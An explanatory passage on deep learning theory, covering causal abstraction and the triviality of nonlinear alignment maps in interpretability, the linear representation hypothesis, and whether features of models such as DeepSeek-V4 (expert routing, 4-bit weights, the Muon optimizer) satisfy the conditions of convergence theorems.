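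*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with weight decay. The network has one hidden layer of at least seven neurons with the activation function $z^2$, and the target is $\tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ for a small $\tau$. Nearly all the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output, so these two dominate $A$. But the network must also learn $x_3x_4$ to fit the rare other inputs. This term has a much larger coefficient, so most of the weight goes to $x_3$ and $x_4$. For any chosen power, some data distribution of this kind makes the two sides of the Ansatz almost uncorrelated at every minimum of the loss. In an experiment with ten neurons, their cosine similarity was below 0.068, where 1 would mean exact proportionality.

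Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer a replacement that holds for any weight matrix $W$ that the network uses only to multiply a vector of activations $h$. Write $h_i$ for the activations on example $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of that example's loss, before weight decay, with respect to them. At a stationary point of the loss with weight decay $\lambda$,

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{\lambda N}\big(g_1 h_1^\top + \dots + g_N h_N^\top\big)$$

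At a stationary point, the gradient of the data loss with respect to $W$ and the weight-decay term $\lambda W$ sum to zero. Multiplying this equation by $W^\top$ gives the formula. In the experiment where the Ansatz failed, the similarity was 0.994.

The new formula applies to almost any architecture, but it is less informative about learning. It follows from stationarity alone, so a network that only memorizes its examples satisfies it too. It also requires training to have converged. On CIFAR-10, its two sides were weakly correlated for most of training and matched closely only near the end.

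## Claims about which algorithm a network carries out

Sharpness depends only on the network and its data, but to claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a researcher also has to match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm. This matching can be contrived even when the network is ordinary. If the claim allows every possible matching, almost every network counts as carrying out almost every algorithm.

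### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers usually say that a network implements an algorithm if we can match the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state. This definition is called causal abstraction.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the task is to decide whether this relation is the same for both pairs. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the objects in the first pair match, $B_2$ records whether those in the second do, and the answer is yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

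If each object is a 0 or a 1, a slightly simplified version of their network is

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$$

where two more ReLU neurons compute the absolute value. An output of 0 means yes and 1 means no. We match $B_1$ to the first two neurons, which are both 0 exactly when the first pair matches, and $B_2$ to the other two.

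An interchange intervention tests this matching. We run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the values of the neurons for one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. Then we do the same with the algorithm's variable and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

| Run | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Algorithm's answer |
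|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | Different | Same | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 0) | Same | Different | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | Same | Same | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both original outputs are no, but after the swap the algorithm and the network both output yes. Their outputs match for all 256 combinations of base and source.

This test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. For bits, an algorithm that instead compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$ gives the same final answer on all 16 inputs. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set all four hidden neurons to 0, although $x_1$ equals $x_3$ only in the first. The network has lost information that this second algorithm needs, so it doesn't implement it.

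### Looking for variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first and second pairs differ and 0 if they match, and two neurons hold $a + b$ and $a - b$. For a base with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and a source with $a = 0$, $b = 1$, the neurons hold (1, 1) and (1, −1). Replacing the base's $a$ with the source's makes both variables 0, so the neurons should hold (0, 0). Swapping whole neurons can't produce this, because the first neuron holds 1 for both inputs.

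The solution is to first change coordinates with an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's values into new coordinates. We apply the map to both runs, swap the coordinates that represent one variable, undo the map and run the rest of the network. In the example, half the sum of the two neurons gives $a$ and half their difference gives $b$, so swapping $a$ gives (0, 0) as required.

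*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search, which learns such a map by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, they could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons until they rotated the layer's coordinates.

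### Any algorithm, with a complicated enough map

The definition requires only that the map be reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map then matches any given algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts and all digital images can.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
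3. At every layer, some setting of the neurons leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The small network above fails the second condition. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights meet it with probability one, if we ignore rounding.

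The proof is easiest to follow for a network with 16 possible inputs and an algorithm with one intermediate variable. The map gives each hidden state two coordinates, and each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first coordinate is enough to determine the variable. Replacing the first coordinate of one input (the base) with that of another (the source) produces a pair that identifies both inputs. Of the 256 possible pairs, 16 come from ordinary runs, where the network already gives the right answer because it solves the task. The other 240 occur only after a swap, so the map's designer can choose which hidden state corresponds to each. For each pair, the designer works out the algorithm's answer, finds an unused hidden state that makes the network give that answer, and has the map send that state to the pair.

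The map therefore contains the answers, much as an explanation could contain them in the first version of the matching sampling principle. The theorem covers only swaps that use values some input can produce, but researchers usually test only those swaps.

### Matching an algorithm to untrained language models

Such a map might exist even if no one can learn it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and tested them on examples they hadn't used in training. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network being studied gives the same answer as the algorithm.

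One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The models were four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task during training. Yet the nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on all four models when their weights were still random.

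These untrained models fail the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But the score counts only runs with a swap, and the map can supply the answer in those runs even if the network has never solved the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

On a version of the two-pairs task, small untrained networks reached over 80%. With linear maps, the algorithm seemed to fit a trained network's early layers much better than its third, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

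The maps didn't always succeed. One deliberately odd algorithm stores the first object unchanged and does all the comparing at the end. When the map for this algorithm was trained on 1,000 examples, it got more than 99% of them right, but when it was trained on 1.28 million, it never got more than 55% of them right. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but the reversible network was probably too small to represent it.

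### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an earlier version of this problem in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a rock passes through physical states $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$, while the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock's history matches the automaton's. John Searle argued similarly in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

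Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails and that we need a better account of implementation. On his account, the mapping must also support counterfactuals. The system must behave correctly both in the run that happened and in those that would have followed from other states and inputs. The labels on the rock's four states don't specify what it would have done if it had started in B. Chalmers also divides the automaton's state into components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends a similar view, that intervening on a system's mechanisms must make systematic differences to its later states.

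In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open system implements one particular run of a program over a limited period. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains a stronger answer for Putnam's side, that someone who may define states in any way, including "this or that" states, can match the counterfactuals too.

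The theorem about networks supports this stronger answer. Causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals, because every interchange intervention tests what would have happened if a variable had had a different value. Under the contrived map, all of these interventions give the right result. Requiring separate parts doesn't exclude the map either, because it gives each variable its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument that plausibly applies to all the earlier causal accounts of implementation.

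Counting only actual neurons as parts would exclude the contrived map, but it would also exclude the trained network whose algorithm appeared only after a rotation. To fix the claim, we therefore have to restrict which maps are acceptable. Unlike the restrictions in earlier sections, this one doesn't limit the architecture or the weights, only how we describe them.

### Allowing only linear maps

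Most researchers allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. A linear map of a 16-neuron layer has 256 adjustable numbers, and the same numbers have to work for every pair of inputs. A designer can no longer choose a separate hidden state for each swap, so the proof doesn't apply to linear maps.

A test that allows only linear maps can miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores in a nonlinear way. It assumes that networks store these variables linearly, which is something we were hoping to find out. We could allow nonlinear maps, but we have no principled way to decide how complicated they may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

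The assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak form, in which they represent only some features this way. The weak form has good support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments that found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and reliably changed a model's behaviour by moving its activations along them. The paper suggests that networks represent features this way because they consist largely of linear operations, which can easily use features stored as directions. However, it describes the strong form as almost certainly false for transformer language models.

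Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which the survey counts as nonlinear. Geiger and colleagues count such features as linear but multidimensional, because the circle lies in a flat plane that a rotation can isolate. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that networks store features linearly from the claim that later layers can read them linearly. Even if both are true, the number of features a layer can store may be exponential in its number of neurons, so the hypothesis needn't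 imply a small capacity.

The survey also warns that evidence about one feature doesn't show that another is linear. A researcher who allows only linear maps therefore needs evidence about the variable in question. That evidence is hard to get with the usual tools. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based alignment search all produce linear features, so their agreement isn't independent support for linearity.

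### When a linear map connects unrelated features

Linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented grammar rule under which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one.

Suppose one layer of a language model contains two numbers. The first, $g$, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but no later layer uses it. The second, $n$, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so $n = -1$. Now take the linear map

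$$(g,\ n) \mapsto (g,\ n - g)$$

and swap only the first coordinate. A base sentence about a man has coordinates (−1, 0), and a source sentence about a woman has (1, −2). The swap gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. In the other direction the result is $n = -3$, and the verb stays singular. Whenever the two subjects differ in gender, the model appears to follow the invented rule, although gender has no effect on its verbs. The map itself connected the two numbers.

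A rotation can't stretch distances, so in this example it could raise $n$ only to 0. But Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can create the same illusion under stricter conditions. In a language model with about a billion parameters, they found a map for the invented rule by rotating a layer and then applying a linear map to just two coordinates.

A more worrying case involves a rule that researchers had proposed, in which a model might add two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 = 91, copying this variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to locate such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition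 fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions to add, although other components may have compensated for their loss.

For the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, which the model does follow, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching output. For the carry and the invented rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

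### Short descriptions and unfamiliar inputs

Another possible restriction is length. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about the complete record of a network's computation. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) defines an algorithm as succinct if its size is below a chosen function of the program's size, which can exclude both the circuit and the record. But to block the triviality theorem, a length limit would also have to cover the map, because the algorithm can be two lines long while the map contains 240 chosen answers.

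Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, because someone can still use the map to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But such a map may lack explanatory value. We usually want to know what a network will do in new situations, and an algorithm helps only if the network treats new inputs in the same way.

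The experiments on untrained models give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data, the maps no longer matched the algorithm to the untrained model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched it perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

However, the maps for the carry also worked on sums outside their training data, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't always enough. Geiger and colleagues point to a more demanding test, in which a model has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers and researchers change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict models' behavior on such variants.

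## Choosing a restriction and measuring what it leaves out

Allowing only linear maps restricts how we describe a network. Most other claims need a restriction on the network itself or on its training. These restrictions come in six kinds.

| Kind of restriction | What it excludes | Can we check it for a given network? | A result it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list, such as "one hidden layer of ReLU neurons" | Every other architecture | Yes | Fixed parities are hard to learn from normally distributed weights |
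| A structural property, such as tameness or equivariance | Endless oscillation, or training that favours some inputs | Usually, from its operations and starting weights | The loss values converge under SGD (tameness) |
| A language of operations, such as tensor programs | Anything nobody can write in the language | Yes, by writing the program | Wide random networks approach a Gaussian process |
| A limit on a resource, such as bits per weight | Tables stored in the digits of a weight | Yes, by counting | Greater accuracy needs more weights |
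| An average over random networks | No network, but the claim may fail on rare ones | No, only for a way of drawing networks | Some methods beat sampling on wide random networks |
| The word "natural" | Whatever its user rejects | No | None |

Average-case claims are harder to apply than the table suggests. Their condition is on the distribution that networks are drawn from, so a single trained network can't satisfy or violate it. To apply such a claim, we would have to treat the network as one draw from the distribution that training produces, and nobody has a usable description of that distribution for a large model.

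### Restriction by list

Some researchers think deep learning succeeds because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. Stated that broadly, the hypothesis also covers procedures designed to memorize. A more careful version covers only fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, trained by SGD, Adam or a similar method on standard tasks such as classifying images or predicting the next word. Its proponents extend it, with less confidence, to reinforcement learning and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

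A list like this records where the evidence comes from, but it gives no reason for limiting the hypothesis to those cases, and it may leave out a choice that matters. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums. It first memorized those sums and did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, it switched to a method based on trigonometry and got nearly all of them right. The architecture, task and data stayed the same, so whether the network had found a simple program depended on when training stopped, which the list omits.

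The names on a list also change their meaning. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a new mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention, and the list doesn't specify whether a model like that still counts as a transformer for the purposes of the hypothesis.

### Expert routing in a current language model

We can test the other restrictions against a model that people use. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two language models whose weights anyone can download. The larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

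DeepSeek-V4-Pro reduces computation with mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. One expert per layer is always used, and the model picks six more from the other 384. In most layers, it scores each of the 384 and picks the six with the highest scores. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896.

If training changes the scores slightly, the expert in sixth place can drop to seventh. The network then replaces it with another expert, and the output jumps. The loss is still tame, because there are finitely many ways to pick six experts out of 384 (about 4 trillion) and finding the highest scores takes only comparisons. Tameness alone guarantees a finite VC dimension, so that theorem covers routing. The convergence theorem of Davis and colleagues does not, because it also requires limited steepness and a jump is infinitely steep.

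Without limited steepness, the theorem's conclusion can be false. Suppose a router has one weight $w$, and each training example has a threshold $u$, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $w$ is above $u$, the router picks an expert that gets the example wrong, for a loss of 1. Otherwise it picks one that gets the example right, for a loss of 0. The average loss is $w$, which has a slope of 1, so training should lower $w$. But the loss on any single example is flat except at the jump, so the software returns a slope of 0 and $w$ never moves, although it isn't at a stationary point. Practical routers usually weight each chosen expert's output by its score, which gives training some signal, but the choice of expert still contributes no slope.

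Routing also seems to cause problems in practice. DeepSeek traced sudden rises in the training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, and found that routing appeared to make them worse. When such a rise occurs, DeepSeek now returns to a slightly earlier point in training and, for a while, uses older weights to choose the experts and the current weights for everything else. Those steps don't follow the gradient of the current loss. *DeepSeek-V4* leaves open why the method works.

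The first three expert layers use hash routing, in which a fixed formula, rather than computed scores, assigns experts to each token based on its number in the vocabulary. This doesn't harm convergence, even though it looks more like a contrived lookup table than anything else in the model. The formula doesn't depend on the weights, so it can't make the loss jump during training. But it breaks equivariance, because renumbering the tokens would change which of them share experts.

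### Position encoding and low precision

Rotary position encoding gives the attention layers information about each token's position. It groups some of the numbers in a vector into pairs, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotation uses sines and cosines, and sine on the whole real line isn't tame.

But positions in DeepSeek-V4 stop at about one million, and training doesn't change the angles. The model rotates 64 numbers per vector, as 32 pairs, so a table with about 64 million entries could replace every sine and cosine it needs. Rotary encoding therefore leaves the loss tame for a fixed maximum length. This argument doesn't work for claims about inputs of every length, because the table would have to be infinite.

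Low precision helps with one theorem but causes problems for another. After pretraining, DeepSeek adapts the model to use 4-bit expert weights, with a scale factor for each group of 32 weights. A 4-bit number has at most 16 values, so its digits can't store a long table, and the model easily meets a limit on bits per weight.

Rounding affects convergence because it again creates jumps. The loss becomes a series of flat steps whose true slope is 0 almost everywhere, which would stop training. DeepSeek therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, computes the slope at the rounded value, and uses that slope to update the copy.

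Suppose the only available values are 0 and 0.5, and the loss is $(q - 0.3)^2$, where $q$ is the rounded weight. If the unrounded copy of the weight is below 0.25, it rounds to 0, where the loss has slope −0.6, so training raises the copy. If the copy is above 0.25, it rounds to 0.5, where the slope is 0.4, so training lowers it. The copy keeps crossing 0.25 even as the steps shrink, provided their sum is infinite, so the loss keeps switching between 0.09 and 0.04 and never converges.

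### The optimizer

The convergence theorem also assumes that each step follows the slope plus noise that averages to zero. DeepSeek trains most of the weights with a different method, Muon, which *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) describes as widely used for large mixture-of-experts language models. Muon combines recent gradients into one matrix and orthogonalizes it. This keeps the directions in which the matrix acts but sets the strength of each to 1, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. For example, a matrix with 3 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere becomes one with 1 and 1 on its diagonal.

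For a matrix with a single entry, Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient. Suppose one training example has the loss $3|w|$ and three others each have the loss $0.5|w - 1|$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0$. SGD settles there because the first example's gradient has size 3, while the other three gradients have a combined size of 1.5 in the opposite direction when $w$ is between 0 and 1. Now suppose Muon uses one example at a time and doesn't combine gradients across steps. Every step then has the same size, and three of the four examples move $w$ toward 1, so $w$ settles there. The average loss at $w = 1$ is 0.75 instead of 0.375, and the point isn't stationary.

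Large batches reduce this bias because they average the gradients before Muon discards their sizes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses up to 94.4 million tokens per step, so the effect is probably much smaller at that size, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything. DeepSeek trains the remaining weights, such as the vectors that represent tokens, with AdamW, a version of Adam. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues proved with a counterexample that Adam can fail to reach the best solution even for a convex loss.

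Muon does help with another assumption of the theorem, that the weights stay bounded. With learning rate $\eta$, each step in DeepSeek-V4 first shrinks a weight matrix by the factor $1 - 0.1\eta$ and then subtracts $\eta$ times an orthogonalized update. Take a matrix whose longer side is 7,168, the width of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The update stretches any vector by a factor of at most $0.18\sqrt{7168} \approx 15.2$. If the matrix itself stretches vectors by at most $S$ before the step, then afterwards it stretches them by at most

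$$(1 - 0.1\eta)\,S + 15.2\,\eta$$

This is less than $S$ whenever $S$ is above 152, so a matrix that starts below that limit stays below it. The limit depends on the shrinking, which is known as weight decay. In the image generators of *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations*, weights and activations kept growing without it, and one kind of training run diverged. Weight decay only partly stopped the growth, so those models use a variant of Muon that fixes the size of the weights.

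We can't settle whether DeepSeek's step sizes meet the theorem's condition, because the condition concerns infinitely many steps and any finite schedule could continue in a way that satisfies it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's learning rate stays at 0.0002 for most of training and ends at 0.00002, after roughly 350,000 steps or somewhat more.

### Pretrained starting weights

The weights are random only at the start of pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to imitate more than ten of them. These later stages start from trained weights. This doesn't affect the convergence theorem or the counting of bits, but no theorem that assumes independent random weights applies to these stages.

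For some pretrained weights, the conclusions of those theorems are also false, since the weights could already compute the target. For ordinary pretrained weights, the theorems don't establish whether the conclusions hold. Treating pretraining and fine-tuning as one long run from a random start might restore equivariance, but a fair shuffle of the inputs would then have to change all 33 trillion tokens of pretraining data in the same way as the new task.

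Theorems about width raise a further problem because they concern networks that differ only in width. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is wider than the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash (7,168 versus 4,096), but it also has more layers (61 versus 43) and more selectable experts (384 versus 256). Its peak learning rate is lower by a factor of 1.35, close to the 1.32 that the square-root rule reported by Haas and colleagues would give. Because the models differ in so many other ways, this is weak evidence for the rule.

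| Part of the model | Condition it meets | Condition it breaks | What can happen without that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned expert routing | Tameness | Limited steepness | Proved: training can stop at a point that isn't stationary |
| Rotary encoding | Tameness, up to a fixed length | Equal treatment of all positions | No proof either way |
| 4-bit weights | Few bits per weight | Steps that follow the true slope | Proved: the loss can switch between two values forever |
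| Muon | Bounded weights, with weight decay | Noise that averages zero | Proved: training can settle at the wrong point |
| Pretrained start | Any start allowed, for convergence | Independent random weights | Proved for preset weights, open for ordinary ones |

"Proved" in the last column means that the theorem's conclusion is false for a small example. Extending the theorem to all routed networks, for example, would therefore require another condition. The small example doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4's training goes wrong. There may well be a restriction that excludes the one-weight router but admits DeepSeek-V4, and finding it would be more useful than finding another counterexample.

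### When a restriction is ad hoc

Adding a condition after every counterexample can look like cheating. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this problem in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue between a teacher and his students about Euler's formula. According to the formula, the number of corners of a flat-faced solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it (16 − 24 + 12 = 4).

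One student insists that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another limits the formula to a domain that looks safe, such as convex solids. A third response is to go back to the proof, which starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This step fails for the hollow cube, which has two separate surfaces. The repaired theorem covers the solids for which the step works, and that condition also explains why the hollow cube is an exception.

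People respond to counterexamples to claims about neural networks in the same three ways. They may reject the counterexample, for instance by saying that a procedure that memorizes pictures and reverses every other answer isn't real training. They may restrict the claim to a safe domain, such as networks with only one hidden layer. Or they may add a condition that the proof needs, such as tameness, because the convergence proof needs a loss made of finitely many smooth pieces.

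Three questions help to tell these responses apart:

1. Can someone who has never seen the counterexample apply the restriction and get the same verdicts?
2. Which step of the proof fails without it?
3. Outside the restriction, does the claim fail for networks other than the one that prompted it?

A condition is useful if it passes all three questions. A monster-barring definition usually fails the first. A safe domain passes the first but often fails the third, because the claim may remain true far outside that domain.

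Among other conditions, the theorem on fixed parities requires that the network have one hidden layer. Shoshani and Shamir wanted a "reasonable" class of networks and chose perhaps the simplest ones that can express parities. Experiments suggest that deeper networks also fail to learn parities.

Shoshani and Shamir assume that the weights have no preferred direction, and their proof uses this to show that the gradients are tiny. They note that other noise with the same symmetry could replace the normal distribution. The claim can fail when the assumption doesn't hold, since networks that start from random signs can learn the full parity.

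For the linear loss, the second question has a satisfactory answer, but nobody knows the answer to the third, because the theorem may also hold for squared loss. Tracing a condition to the proof shows that it isn't arbitrary, but not that it is necessary, since a different proof might not need it.

Taste is a poor guide to choosing a restriction. Tameness allows ReLU networks that read tables from the digits of their weights, which nobody would build, but excludes the sine function on the whole real line. When a restriction matches exactly what its author finds natural, we should check whether it came from the proof or from the author's preferences.

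### When excluded networks become useful

The main objection to restrictions is that an architecture excluded as pathological today may be used in practice later. Excluding sine once seemed to sacrifice little, because a classifier with the single weight $a$ in $\sin(ax)$ already has infinite VC dimension. But in 2020, Vincent Sitzmann and colleagues introduced SIREN, a network that uses sine as its activation function.

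A SIREN typically stores one picture, sound or shape. For a picture, it takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. Sine suits this job because its derivative is a shifted sine, so the network can match the target's slopes as well as its values. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. SIREN also needed carefully scaled starting weights to train well, which may be one reason sine had been unpopular.

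Large language models now use sines too, but for rotary encoding rather than as activation functions. Rounding also appears in both theory and practice. Yarotsky's fixed-size networks, which can approximate any continuous function, use the floor function, and engineers now routinely round weights to 4 bits.

The theorems still hold, but this shows that a ban on sine was too broad. The coordinates in a picture have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. If no weight exceeds 300, then $\sin(wx)$ changes sign at most 95 times on that range. With bounded inputs and weights, a sine network is tame and has a finite VC dimension. The pathological classifier's weight stays below $\pi$, but it requires inputs that grow without limit. Limiting both the weights and the inputs therefore excludes the pathology and keeps SIREN.

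In other cases too, the restriction should remove the ability that the counterexample relies on, such as unlimited oscillation, rather than the particular function that provided it. The restriction is then less likely to exclude something useful later, although it still could.

### What a narrow theorem can show

A theorem can be informative even if it covers almost nothing in use, because its proof may reveal a mechanism. The proof that fixed parities are hard is a good example. Take a neuron without a bias whose weights have no preferred direction. Shoshani and Shamir want to know how strong a signal it gets from a parity $p$, on average over the neuron's weights. They write the mean square of that signal as an average over two independent inputs $x$ and $y$:

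$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,p(x)\,p(y)\,\Pr(\text{the neuron is active on both } x \text{ and } y)\,\big]$$

The probability depends only on how similar the two inputs are. If we write each input's $n$ bits as ±1 and let $t$ be the average of the products $x_iy_i$, then $t = 1$ for identical inputs and $t = -1$ for opposite ones. The probability is $(\pi - \arccos t)/2\pi$, which we can expand in powers of $t$.

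If the parity involves $k$ bits, every power below the $k$-th contributes nothing, because it multiplies together too few bits to match the parity. The remaining powers make tiny contributions. For the parity of all $n$ bits, with $n$ odd, the average for the first remaining power is $n!/n^n$, which is 0.22 for 3 bits and 0.00014 for 11.

The calculation shows that the parity is hard for such a neuron because the neuron's response changes too gradually from one input to the next to match a function that flips whenever a single bit changes. This explanation doesn't depend on having one hidden layer, so it gives some reason to expect similar failures in larger networks. It also indicates where to look for exceptions. Shoshani and Shamir mention an earlier result in which a network learns parities slightly better than chance, but its whole-number starting weights and bump-shaped activation function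 both depart from the calculation's assumptions.

A mechanism in a small model may still be unimportant in a large one, so the reply to the objection also needs evidence from experiments on larger networks.

### Whether deep learning can have a scientific theory

Researchers disagree about whether such mechanisms will ever add up to a theory of the networks people use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that they will. It proposes a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict summary quantities in typical cases rather than prove worst-case bounds. The paper expects this theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases" and accepts that limitation in exchange for a simple picture. A contrived network that broke the theory would then show where it stops applying, without refuting it.

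Different architectures often behave alike. For example, diffusion models built on transformers and those built on convolutions generate nearly identical images from the same random noise. This suggests defining natural architectures experimentally, as those that share such behaviours. It would be circular to then claim that natural architectures share the behaviours used to define them, so we would have to choose the class using some behaviours and test it on others. The paper also reports that how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

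The best practical example of infinite-width theory is maximal update scaling, which lets engineers reuse a small model's learning rate on a larger one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concedes that the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. In real models, the width is much smaller than the size of the dataset. Sceptics add that toy models give much the same scaling rules, so the method's success is weak evidence for the more elaborate theory.

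*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason for pessimism about an older approach. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on random labels. One network learned the random labels of 95.2% of ImageNet's training images. The same architecture, trained in the same way on the true labels, does well on new images. The two runs differ only in their labels, so nothing they share, including the architecture, can explain why only one generalizes.

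Given this result, a claim that a class of networks generalizes has to restrict the data or the target too, however carefully it defines the class. *Position* (2025) proposes compositional sparsity as one such restriction. A function is compositionally sparse if we can build it from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables.

By the usual count, approximating an arbitrary function of eight inputs with limited steepness to within 0.1 takes on the order of $10^8$ weights. If the function is a tree of seven functions with two inputs each, the count drops to about $7 \times 10^2$, ignoring constant factors. Parities are also compositionally sparse, since we can multiply the bits in pairs, but gradient descent still has great trouble learning them. The 2025 *Position* paper acknowledges that researchers know much less about how networks learn such functions than about how they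 represent them. It adds that hints about the structure often make learning much easier, which fits the result that transformers learn parities when the data include intermediate products.

The Alignment Forum post's author doesn't want theorists to stop. Comments on the post call for more investment in theory, but describe the ambitions of learning mechanics as so reduced that the field is no longer interesting. The author later became slightly more optimistic about one line of work. Another commenter defends the field by comparing it to early twentieth-century physics, whose tools explained only small parts of what happens in the sun until physicists had enough of them. The author replies that those physicists already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, and that deep learning has only rudimentary equivalents of that knowledge.

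*Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine learning research, points out that theories in other sciences usually hold only in limited situations. It concludes that experiments should be free to establish facts about networks before any theory explains them. Accepting such theories lowers the standard for a good theory but makes its limits more important, because a partial theory is useful only to people who know where it applies.

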